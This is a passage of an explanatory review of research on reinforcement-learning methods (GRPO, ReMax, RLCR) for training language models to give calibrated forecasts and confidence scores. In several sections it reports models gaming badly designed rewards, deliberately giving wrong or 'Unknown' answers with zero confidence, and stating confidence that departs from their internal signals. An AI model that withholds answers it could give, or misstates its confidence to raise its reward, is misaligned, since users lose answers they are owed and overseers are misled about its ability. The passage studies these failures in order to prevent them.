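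The modified run's forecasts may also have stayed cautious because training changed the model less. Both versions of GRPO used the same penalty for changing the model too fast, but the advantages are smaller without the division, so the penalty has more relative weight. This could explain some of the fall from 39.3% to 7.9%.

Removing the normalisation did not prevent a separate problem, garbled prose. On a question about the quarterback Patrick Mahomes, the model switched between English and Chinese within a sentence. Other traces were missing parts of words or trailed off into fragments. Because all the tokens of an answer share one advantage, training reinforces a garbled trace with a good forecast as strongly as a clear trace with the same forecast.

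The guardrails reduced the reward for answers that contained stray non-English passages or random strings of characters, or that gave no explanation. The researchers also limited answer length and set a rule for stopping training early. In the larger run with guardrails, gibberish became rarer and many forecasts that would have been 0 became small positive numbers, but fragments such as "Looking a... ould impact the price" remained. Both the guardrails and the amount of data changed in this run, so it is unclear which helped. An answer could also avoid the deduction for a missing explanation by giving one that did not support its forecast.

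### As calibrated as the market, but less informed

ReMax gave the best results. The latest version of the paper compares ReMax's average over seven forecasts with OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, and with Polymarket's price at the moment of each forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.162 | 0.043 |
| ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.193 | 0.042 |
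| OpenAI o1 | 0.197 | 0.090 |
| Modified GRPO, larger question set | 0.197 | 0.050 |
| Untrained model | 0.214 | 0.118 |

ReMax and o1 differ significantly in calibration, but not in Brier score. A single forecast from the same ReMax model had a Brier score of 0.195 and an ECE of 0.044, so averaging seven forecasts is not the main reason for the calibration difference. The extra data also made little difference. A single forecast from ReMax trained on only the first 10,000 questions had a Brier score of 0.197 and an ECE of 0.051, and the gap between the two models was within the noise.

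ReMax and the market have almost the same ECE, but the market's Brier score is better by 0.031, so the market must be much better at separating events that happen from events that do not. A rough calculation suggests that most of ReMax's own improvement came from better calibration. If the calibration gaps were about equal across the probability scale, the reliability term of the Brier score would be roughly the square of the ECE. It would then have fallen from about 0.014 in the untrained model to 0.002, which is more than half of the total improvement of 0.021. On the same assumption, o1 separated likely from unlikely events about as well as ReMax, and its Brier score was worse only because its calibration was worse.

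The model's forecasts contained some information that market prices lacked. Turtel and colleagues simulated buying or selling one share in every market according to the model's forecast, with a one-cent charge per trade. The ReMax average earned $52 on $433 of stakes. Almost all of the profit came from markets priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were close to 0% or 100%, betting against the market did no better than chance. Stale prices in thinly traded markets could account for part of the profit.

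### Overconfidence in a model that does not reason

Turtel and colleagues suspected that normalisation caused the extreme forecasts. They argued that dividing by the spread of rewards hides how much an overconfident forecaster loses when it is wrong. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this idea in a setting where they knew the true probabilities.

The simulation had 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true chance, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each question's outcome was drawn at random with that chance. A table of adjustable weights stood in for the language model and picked one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. The setup included no news articles or written reasoning, and the reward was the log score.

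Under ordinary GRPO, the model ended up predicting 0.99 for every category with a true chance above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below. Without the normalisation, which divides by the spread of the rewards, it learned the true chances almost exactly. It also did so under two algorithms that do not divide by the spread: PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward, and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group.

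Bereket and Leskovec then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on questions about biological experiments. Given a gene and a pattern of gene activity in human cells, the model had to estimate the probability that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the pattern. The correct answer was yes for half of the questions. The test used genes whose suppression the model had not seen in training.

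| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | AUROC, simulation | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

AUROC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not, with ties counting half. Ordinary GRPO lost some AUROC because it gave the same forecast to a 55% event and a 95% event. All four algorithms put about the same share of forecasts on the correct side of 0.5 (75% in the simulation and 67% or 68% on the genes), so a trainer who tracked only this cruder measure would have missed the problem.

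In the simulation, Bereket and Leskovec also varied how tightly they capped the amount one update can move the model. The results hardly changed, which ruled out the cap as another possible cause.

The gene figure for ordinary GRPO comes from late in a long training run. The model's reward on validation questions began to fall early, but the researchers tested it at the same point as the others to see where it would settle. Stopping earlier would probably have improved its calibration, but it would not have removed the cause of the miscalibration.

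### How dividing by the spread changes the target

The four forecasts used earlier to illustrate GRPO show the problem. The event has a true chance of 0.7, and the reward is the negative Brier score. Without normalisation, the honest forecast of 0.7 has the highest average advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.088 if the event happens and 0.210 if it does not, changes the ranking.

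| Forecast | Normalised advantage if the event happens | If it does not | Average, at 70 to 30 | Average without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.39 | +1.08 | −0.64 | −0.0175 |
| 0.6 | −0.37 | +0.56 | −0.09 | +0.0125 |
| 0.7 | +0.42 | −0.06 | +0.28 | +0.0225 |
| 0.9 | +1.33 | −1.58 | +0.46 | −0.0175 |

Before the division, the forecast of 0.9 gains 0.12 when it is right and loses 0.33 when it is wrong. Afterwards, the gain is 1.33 and the loss is 1.58. The two are almost the same size, and the gain comes more than twice as often, so GRPO reinforces 0.9 most strongly.

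When a group contains only two different answers, the better one always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, so the size of the gap between them has no effect. The DPO study ranked its pairs by the same rule. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the same problem in a related task, where a higher confidence target should increase the penalty for wrong answers. Normalisation cancels that increase when a group contains only two different rewards, and the remedy was again to drop the division.

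Bereket and Leskovec derived the general formula. Let p be the true chance of the event, σ₁ the typical spread of rewards within a group when the event happens, and σ₀ the spread when it does not. A correct update would weight the two outcomes by p and 1 − p. Normalisation divides each weight by the spread for that outcome, so the model learns as if the true chance were

target = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

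The derivation assumes large groups, but the table shows the same push in a group of four. If the two spreads are equal, the target is p, as it should be. They are roughly equal when the model's forecasts are scattered evenly between 0 and 1. When the forecasts gather on one side of 0.5, the spreads differ and the target moves away from p.

Suppose all the forecasts in a group lie close to some value m. Under the Brier score, a small change in a forecast near m changes the reward in proportion to 1 − m if the event happens, and in proportion to m if it does not. The spreads σ₁ and σ₀ are therefore in the ratio 1 − m to m, and the target becomes

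target = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − m))

If the true chance is 0.7 and the model's forecasts are bunched near 0.7, the target is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. The forecasts were already right, but training now pulls them upward. When they reach 0.845, the target is 0.927, and when they reach 0.927, it is 0.967, and so on towards 1. In practice, the forecasts rise gradually, and the target stays above them.

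The formula is simpler when written in odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. The target odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. Bayesian updating uses the same multiplication to combine new evidence with an earlier estimate, so normalisation multiplies in the same evidence again each time the target moves. How fast the forecasts move towards 0 or 1 depends on how far the true chance is from 0.5.

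| True chance | First target | Second target | Third target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.967 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.9998 |

If the true chance is exactly 0.5, the target equals the model's current forecast, so training does not correct a mistaken forecast toward 0.5. In a short training run, forecasts for events with chances near 0.5 may still look reasonable when forecasts for likely events are already close to 1.

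Switching to another proper score would not help with tightly bunched forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec demonstrated the bias for the log and Brier scores and suspected that it was general. It does hold for all smooth strictly proper scores, because they have their best expected value at the honest report. At that point, a slight change in the report must gain as much on average from one outcome as it loses from the other. The reward's sensitivities to the report under the two outcomes are therefore in the ratio 1 − m to m, which produces the runaway target when rewards are normalised.

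The division does no comparable harm in mathematics, where GRPO began. A maths problem has one fixed answer, so dividing every reward in a group by the same positive number changes how much that problem counts relative to others, but not which response is best. A forecasting question, however, could have resolved either way, and the divisor depends on how it resolved.

### Extreme numbers and poor reasoning

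Lee and colleagues instead argued that probabilities near 0% or 100% after long training probably mean the model is not searching or reasoning properly, and they suggested remedies such as stopping training early. That concern makes sense when a model sees the same outcomes repeatedly and can memorise them. It applies less well to the Polymarket experiment, because the model saw each question only once.

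The simulation further weakens the link between extreme forecasts and reasoning. Bereket and Leskovec's table of weights did no reasoning, yet normalisation alone drove it to the ends of its scale. A language model trained in the same way could weigh evidence on both sides and still give a forecast of 1. The trace with "unless I'm missing something" may be an example, because its wording kept a sign of doubt while its forecast became extreme, but a single trace cannot settle this.

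Good calibration does not guarantee good reasoning either. Bereket and Leskovec acknowledged that their model might make calibrated gene predictions without reasoning carefully about uncertainty. They also found that telling the untrained model the base rate of strong effects in the data made its predictions worse.

### Questions with more than two outcomes

When a question has two outcomes, the distortion eventually pushes any forecast other than 0.5 towards 0 or 1, but its direction is less predictable when there are three or more. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to these questions, such as which of several candidates will win an election. Its Proposition 2 has two parts.

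If GRPO only subtracts the group average, the expected update points in the same direction as the correct one and is 1 − 1/G times as large, where G is the number of answers in the group. With 16 answers, it is 15/16 as large.

If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the target changes. In the limit of large groups, the probability that the model learns to report for each outcome is proportional to

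true chance of the outcome / spread of rewards if that outcome occurs

The actual formula adds a tiny constant to each spread to prevent division by zero. The target stays correct only if every outcome has the same spread.

Suppose candidates A, B and C have true chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model's sampled answers differ somewhat. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical sets of reward spreads.

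| Reward spread if A, B or C wins | Target for A, B and C | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 50%, 30%, 20% | None |
| 0.06, 0.12, 0.12 | 67%, 20%, 13% | More confident in A |
| 0.125, 0.15, 0.05 | 40%, 20%, 40% | C rises to equal A |

In the last row, the sampled answers would score almost the same if C won. Dividing by this small spread magnifies the remaining differences, and C ends up with twice the probability it should have. Ye and colleagues proved that the distortion sharpens a forecast whenever more likely outcomes have smaller spreads, as in the second row. Otherwise, it can flatten the forecast or move probability from one candidate to another.

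Flattening can also happen on a yes-or-no question when the model favors the less likely answer. If the true chance is 0.7 but the forecasts are bunched near 0.3, the two-outcome formula gives a target of 0.5. The effect is temporary, because the target keeps rising as the forecasts improve and eventually passes 0.7.

### Testing normalisation on real events

Ye and colleagues then trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searches for its own news, with and without normalisation. They did this with both a Brier reward and a log reward, keeping the other settings the same. The test covered 230 later events, most of them with more than two possible outcomes. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all options, so it runs from 0 to 2.

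| Reward | Normalisation | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts, out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Both runs with normalisation did about as badly as splitting the probability evenly across the options, which scored 0.771 in the study's main evaluation. The untrained model scored 0.731 there, so training with normalisation appears to have made the forecasts worse. They got worse as training went on, both on the score used as the reward and on the other score.

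Invalid answers explain part of the gap under the Brier reward, because each one received the worst possible score of 2. Excluding them gives averages of roughly 0.714 with normalisation and 0.672 without, which cuts the gap by about half. Under the log reward, excluding them hardly changes the gap. Ye and colleagues also compared each pair of runs only on forecasts valid in both, and the runs without normalisation still scored significantly better.

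The accuracy of the model's favourite outcome did not differ significantly. The Brier score worsened mainly in its reliability term, and the forecasts had come to put too much probability on the favourite. Flattening is possible in theory but did not occur in these runs.

In the Polymarket runs, a fixed penalty on changing the model may have restrained the modified version. The experiment by Ye and colleagues also resolves this doubt, because it used no such penalty and normalisation still made the forecasts too extreme. Their theorem does not describe the experiment exactly, because it assumes that all the answers in a group rest on the same evidence, while each of the 16 attempts in a training group ran its own searches.

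Capping the log score can also push forecasts towards zero. To avoid infinite penalties, Ye and colleagues scored the probability assigned to the actual outcome as 0.001 if it was any lower. If an outcome's true chance is 0.0005, reporting 0 brings the same penalty as reporting 0.0005 if it occurs, and the model can move the spare probability to another outcome. The capped score is therefore not quite proper. The cap cannot explain the difference between the two log-reward runs, because both used it.

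### The cost of leaving normalisation out

Developers normalise rewards to keep training steady when some questions produce much larger rewards than others. Turtel and colleagues warned that training without normalisation is more sensitive to unusual results, although the Brier score limits this danger on yes-or-no questions because no single penalty can exceed 1.

The risk is greater when a model is trained on several rewards at once. In *GDPO* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to call software tools, with one reward for making the correct call and another for using the required format. With normalisation, 76% of its outputs had the correct format. Without it, none did, although the calls were almost as accurate (29% against 30%).

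Forecast training often similarly combines rewards, adding penalties for gibberish or unreadable answers to the score for the probability. Ye and colleagues' reward included format penalties, and their Brier runs produced 3 invalid answers without normalisation and 121 with it. Dropping normalisation therefore does not necessarily break the format, but trainers who drop it should check whether answers are readable separately from whether forecasts are accurate.

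## Training models to state confidence in short answers

On a Polymarket question, a model only has to state the probability of a given event. On a trivia or mathematics question, it also has to produce an answer, and it states the probability that this answer is right. The model can therefore evade the question and protect its score by giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence.

### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

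Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always better. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so a model isn't penalized for claiming certainty every time. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, write that such rewards produce "good test-takers" rather than "honest communicators".

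An exam can discourage guessing by taking off points for wrong answers. The computer scientist Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a scheme in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold announced in advance. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Wu and colleagues tried training a model on this scheme, with a random threshold in each prompt. In early runs, the model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when there was no penalty for wrong answers. They then had the model state its confidence instead, which lets the user decide afterwards whether to rely on the answer.

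### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this approach RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of how the answer could be wrong, and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns

- 1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right
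- −q² if the answer is wrong

The reward is the usual one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

Their theorem assumes that each possible answer has some chance p of being right, given the information the model has. It proves two things. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p. Among answers with confidence set in this way, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. The first part holds because the Brier score is proper and the correctness point does not depend on q. The second follows from working out what an honest report of p earns on average:

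p[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p² = p²

Since p² rises with p, the model never gains by replacing its most likely answer with a less likely one. The theorem describes the optimal policy but does not guarantee that training will find it.

Wu and colleagues derived the same reward as RLCR from the exam scheme. They assumed that a user discards any answer with a confidence below a threshold t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They rescaled the scores to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for a discarded one. Averaged over all thresholds, an answer with stated confidence q scores 2q − q² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong.

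### When a deliberate mistake pays

If the log score replaces the Brier score, a right answer with stated confidence q earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). The model can then score higher by answering wrongly on purpose than by making an honest attempt. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns ln 1 = 0, while an honest attempt with a 0.5 chance of success and a stated confidence of 0.5 earns 0.31 if it is right and −0.69 if it is wrong, for an average of about −0.19.

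The table gives the expected reward when the model states its chance honestly. In the third column, the Brier penalty counts double.

| Chance of being right | RLCR (Brier) | Double Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate mistake) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

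An honest attempt scores higher on average than a deliberate mistake only if its chance of being correct is above about 65% under the log score, or above 50% under the double Brier score.

Boundedness matters because the reward for correctness has to outweigh any penalty the model could avoid by giving a predictably wrong answer. Damani and colleagues show that, at every confidence p, the correctness reward must be at least the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of one point is enough. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite reward is enough. A bounded score guarantees only that some finite reward is enough, and that reward may be more than one point. Twice the Brier score, for example, needs a reward of 2.

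*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to rewards where the bonus for correctness varies with confidence. For a proper score, the paper's condition reduces to requiring that a right answer given with zero confidence earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition because both answers earn 0, but the double Brier score does not, because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0.

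Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem on a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five possible results and had to predict the next one. The prompt allowed it to enter −1 with zero confidence if it was unsure. When trained with the log version, the model did this almost every time, which gave it zero accuracy and a perfect calibration score. When trained with RLCR, it made real predictions and got 34% right. The log version did not cause this problem on HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Its accuracy there was 59.5%, against 62.1% for RLCR. The toy prompt explicitly offered the −1 option, which may partly explain the difference, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries.

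Tan and colleagues did find deliberate failure on ordinary question sets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under different rewards, without standard-deviation normalisation. For the trivia questions in the table, they took HotpotQA questions and removed two source texts at random from each. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Trivia, easy | Trivia, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
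|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Double Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Log | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Log, at about a fifth of the weight | 62.7% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 42.6% |

On the trivia questions, training with the double Brier score cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. In some runs, the model ended up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The theory does not explain why the same reward made accuracy collapse on DeepMath but barely changed it on BigMath, and the researchers leave that question open.

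Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalize slight overconfidence less than equal underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. Honest reporting maximizes expected reward under all of them, yet models trained with the first kind tended to be more overconfident than models trained with the second. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

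For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, leaving out standard-deviation normalisation as Turtel and colleagues had done. One run used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions and both in another third, so the model had to detect when information was missing. A second run used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested each model on similar questions and on five or six other sets, including science, common sense and obscure facts.

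| Trained on | Method | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trivia | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trivia | Correctness only, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Trivia | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | Untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
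| Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | Correctness only, confidence from a second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered the model's stated confidence and also made it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training on trivia, the AUROC (here, the chance that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one) was 0.69 with RLCR, compared with 0.50, no better than chance, with correctness-only training. On unfamiliar question sets, however, the RLCR model's stated confidence still differed from its actual accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average.

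Two other groups retrained models with RLCR as a baseline for their own methods (Lee and Lee, 2026, *RL-ARC*; Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*). Both found that RLCR improved calibration but reduced accuracy more than the original study had reported.

| Study and task | Model | Correctness only: accuracy, ECE | RLCR: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, trivia | Qwen3-8B | 62.7%, 0.36 | 61.8%, 0.23 |
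| Lee and Lee, maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, maths | Llama-8B | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 |
| Fan and colleagues, maths | Qwen3-8B | 70.6%, 0.20 | 68.2%, 0.16 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | Qwen3-8B | 58.1%, 0.18 | 55.3%, 0.08 |

Both groups had less reason to tune RLCR than their own methods, which may explain part of the loss. But the theorem rules out a conflict between accuracy and calibration only for a perfectly trained model. A real model may have to give up some accuracy for better calibration, or the reverse.

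Training with this reward does not always lower accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with the same reward and a different algorithm, PPO. On problems from a 2024 competition, accuracy was 75.5%, against 70.5% with a correctness reward, and a smoothed version of the ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.03. They then tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and it answered only about 6% correctly. Its calibration error on this set fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46 after, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. They conclude that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge. The better ranking of answers supports this, but with 6% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.46, the model was still wildly overconfident on these questions.

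### Does writing about doubt help?

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write about its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes by testing the trivia-trained models with and without the written analysis.

| Training reward | Written analysis | ECE, trivia | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
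| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. The analysis also helped, but it lengthened the RLCR model's output on trivia from 113 tokens to 249. Asking an ordinary model to reflect on its doubts without changing the reward helped little.

The researchers also tested whether the analysis contained useful information by training separate classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. They trained some on the RLCR model's text with the confidence removed and others on the output of the correctness-only model, which had no analysis. Small classifiers did better with the analysis, but a 7-billion-parameter classifier did about as well without it, presumably because it could find the weak points in the solution by itself. The analysis seems to make explicit signs of error that are already in the solution.

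On mathematics, the analyses stayed generic and rarely mentioned particular steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses by the larger DeepSeek-R1 before the reinforcement learning. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. A short warning against this in the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

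Fan and colleagues got a different result with their method, which trains the confidence directly. Removing the written analysis lowered accuracy on mathematics from 75.3% to 70.9% and left the ECE almost unchanged, though they ran this comparison only once. In their set-up, thinking about possible errors seems to have improved accuracy more than calibration.

Lee and Lee have the model state its confidence in its reasoning separately from its confidence in its answer. Training penalizes high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right. On mathematics, this brought Qwen2.5-7B's ECE down to 0.18 and recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the training still checks only the final answer, so it treats sound reasoning that ends in a small mistake as bad reasoning.

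### A dozen confidence levels

A model can state any percentage, but in practice it uses very few. Fan and colleagues counted how many different cut-offs a user could apply to the confidences, for instance to accept only answers above a certain level. RLCR allowed 15 on mathematics and 12 on code, while their own method, CREDO, allowed 372 and 932. CREDO reserves two special tokens and uses the probability of one relative to the other as the confidence, instead of having the model write a number. It adjusts that probability directly during training.

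The scoring rule is part of the explanation. If the same trace ends in 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half, its expected Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always ended in 0.7, so training favors one fixed number for each trace. That does not explain why thousands of different traces share the same dozen numbers. This pattern does not come from calibration training. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that six models, simply prompted for a confidence from 0 to 100, used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values, all round numbers, covered at least 78% of each model's answers.

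A model's token probabilities contain more detailed information about its confidence than the number it writes. In the classification tasks tested in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), the written confidences took at most 12 distinct values on any dataset, while averages over all the digits the model might have written took at least 630. When Fan and colleagues applied this averaging to RLCR on mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the ECE stayed at 0.16. Writing a single number therefore lost some information about which answers were better, but did not cause the miscalibration.

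Damani and colleagues, by contrast, found that RLCR's confidences on trivia spread across the whole range, with many between 0.4 and 0.8. The two findings are compatible, since a dozen distinct values are enough to fill a chart with ten bars. Using only evenly spaced values would do little harm, because rounding every probability to the nearest 0.1 typically adds less than 0.001 to the Brier score. The harm comes when many right and wrong answers get the same confidence, because no cut-off can then separate them.

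### Rival answers and lists of answers

If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 1. RLCR's reward doesn't enforce this because it scores each answer separately. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. On trivia, the sums clustered around 1. On unfamiliar question sets, they were often higher, though closer to 1 than after training that rewarded only correctness. The model could still be highly confident in two contradictory answers. Better calibration seems to make confidences somewhat more coherent, at least on familiar questions. Forecasts of related events have to satisfy more complicated constraints.

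Training only for correctness also discourages the model from giving alternative answers. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) describes a group of problems that a model cannot tell apart, where the answer is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%. Always answering A is right 70% of the time, while answering A and B in those proportions is right 58% of the time, so a correctness reward trains the model to stop answering B. The paper instead applies a strictly proper score to the distribution of the model's answers. This score is highest when the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time.

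Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, instead trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score of the three confidences. In one example, a feverish, underweight patient is coughing up blood, and the model gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. This trace is more fox-like than one that argues for a single diagnosis, but the format requires three candidates, so training alone doesn't explain the difference.

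On medical cases with several correct diagnoses, the lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. Three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR contained 0.65, partly because they often repeated each other. But the first diagnosis on the list was right less often (43% against 55%), although its confidence was just as well calibrated.

On hard trivia questions with missing information, the model was overconfident in its lists of answers. The ECE of the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, even though fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer. It should have left most of the probability unassigned, which the rules allowed, but it did not learn to do so in training.

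*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) also has models state a probability for each possible answer. It reports that reinforcement learning improved the calibration of the whole distribution, not just of the chosen answer.

### Is a calibrated number an honest one?

A model can appear well calibrated on a test just because its usual confidence happens to match its accuracy there. In tests by Damani and colleagues, the model trained only for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence in almost every answer. It therefore looked very well calibrated on a common-sense test, where it was right about 90% of the time. Across the other question sets, answers with a stated confidence of 80% to 90% were right only about 30% of the time.

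A stricter test compares the model's stated confidence with its internal state. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls a match between the two "faithful calibration" and distinguishes it from a match between stated confidence and the facts. RLCR rewards only the match with the facts. If a model's internal signals are informative, using them can increase its reward, but training may not teach it to do so.

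Several studies have found that language models' stated confidence is a worse guide to whether their answers are right than their internal activity is. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Their stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, but probes (simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity) do so with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

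The gap can remain after a model has learned to forecast. Researchers have used RLCR-style rewards on open-ended news questions, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines a trained forecaster on such questions. When the model stated 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, it was right 44% of the time. A probe of its internal activity had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated number. Part of the probe's good calibration comes from fitting it to known outcomes. The result shows that the model's internal activity contained better information than its stated number conveyed, but not that the model held one belief and reported another.

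*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to fix the mismatch by reading the model's internal signal of accuracy and steering the stated confidence towards it. But a model may not have one stable level of confidence to report. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) asked for confidence in different formats and found a correlation of 0.126 between two of them, far below the 0.60 it had set as the minimum for a stable property.

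The deliberate mistakes described earlier are a different kind of dishonesty. A model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence states its chance of being right accurately, and comparing that number with its internal state would show no discrepancy, but the model withholds an answer it could have given. Comparing its accuracy with that of the same model trained with a correctness-only reward can reveal this, which calibration scores cannot do.

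## Answering "Unknown": training on open-ended questions from the news

A reward can teach a model to withhold answers even when, in theory, withholding never increases the reward. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to forecast events in the news. Under the RLCR reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. A small change to the reward reduced that share to about 4%. They called the finished model OpenForecaster8B.

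The model has to come up with its own answer and state its confidence in it. One question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko). The researchers had three objections to training mainly on prediction-market questions. People write these questions by hand, so there are few of them. Their topics lean towards sport, US politics and cryptocurrency. Most are yes-or-no, so bad reasoning still has a good chance of being rewarded.

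### Making questions from articles

The researchers started with 248,321 English-language articles that five news outlets, including Forbes and the Hindustan Times, published between June 2023 and April 2025. The language model DeepSeek-v3 wrote up to three questions per article, and another model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked and edited them.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 writes the questions | 744,963 |
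| Llama-4-Maverick checks that the article settles each one | 295,274 |
| It picks the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| It rewrites or rejects questions that reveal the answer | 150,500 |
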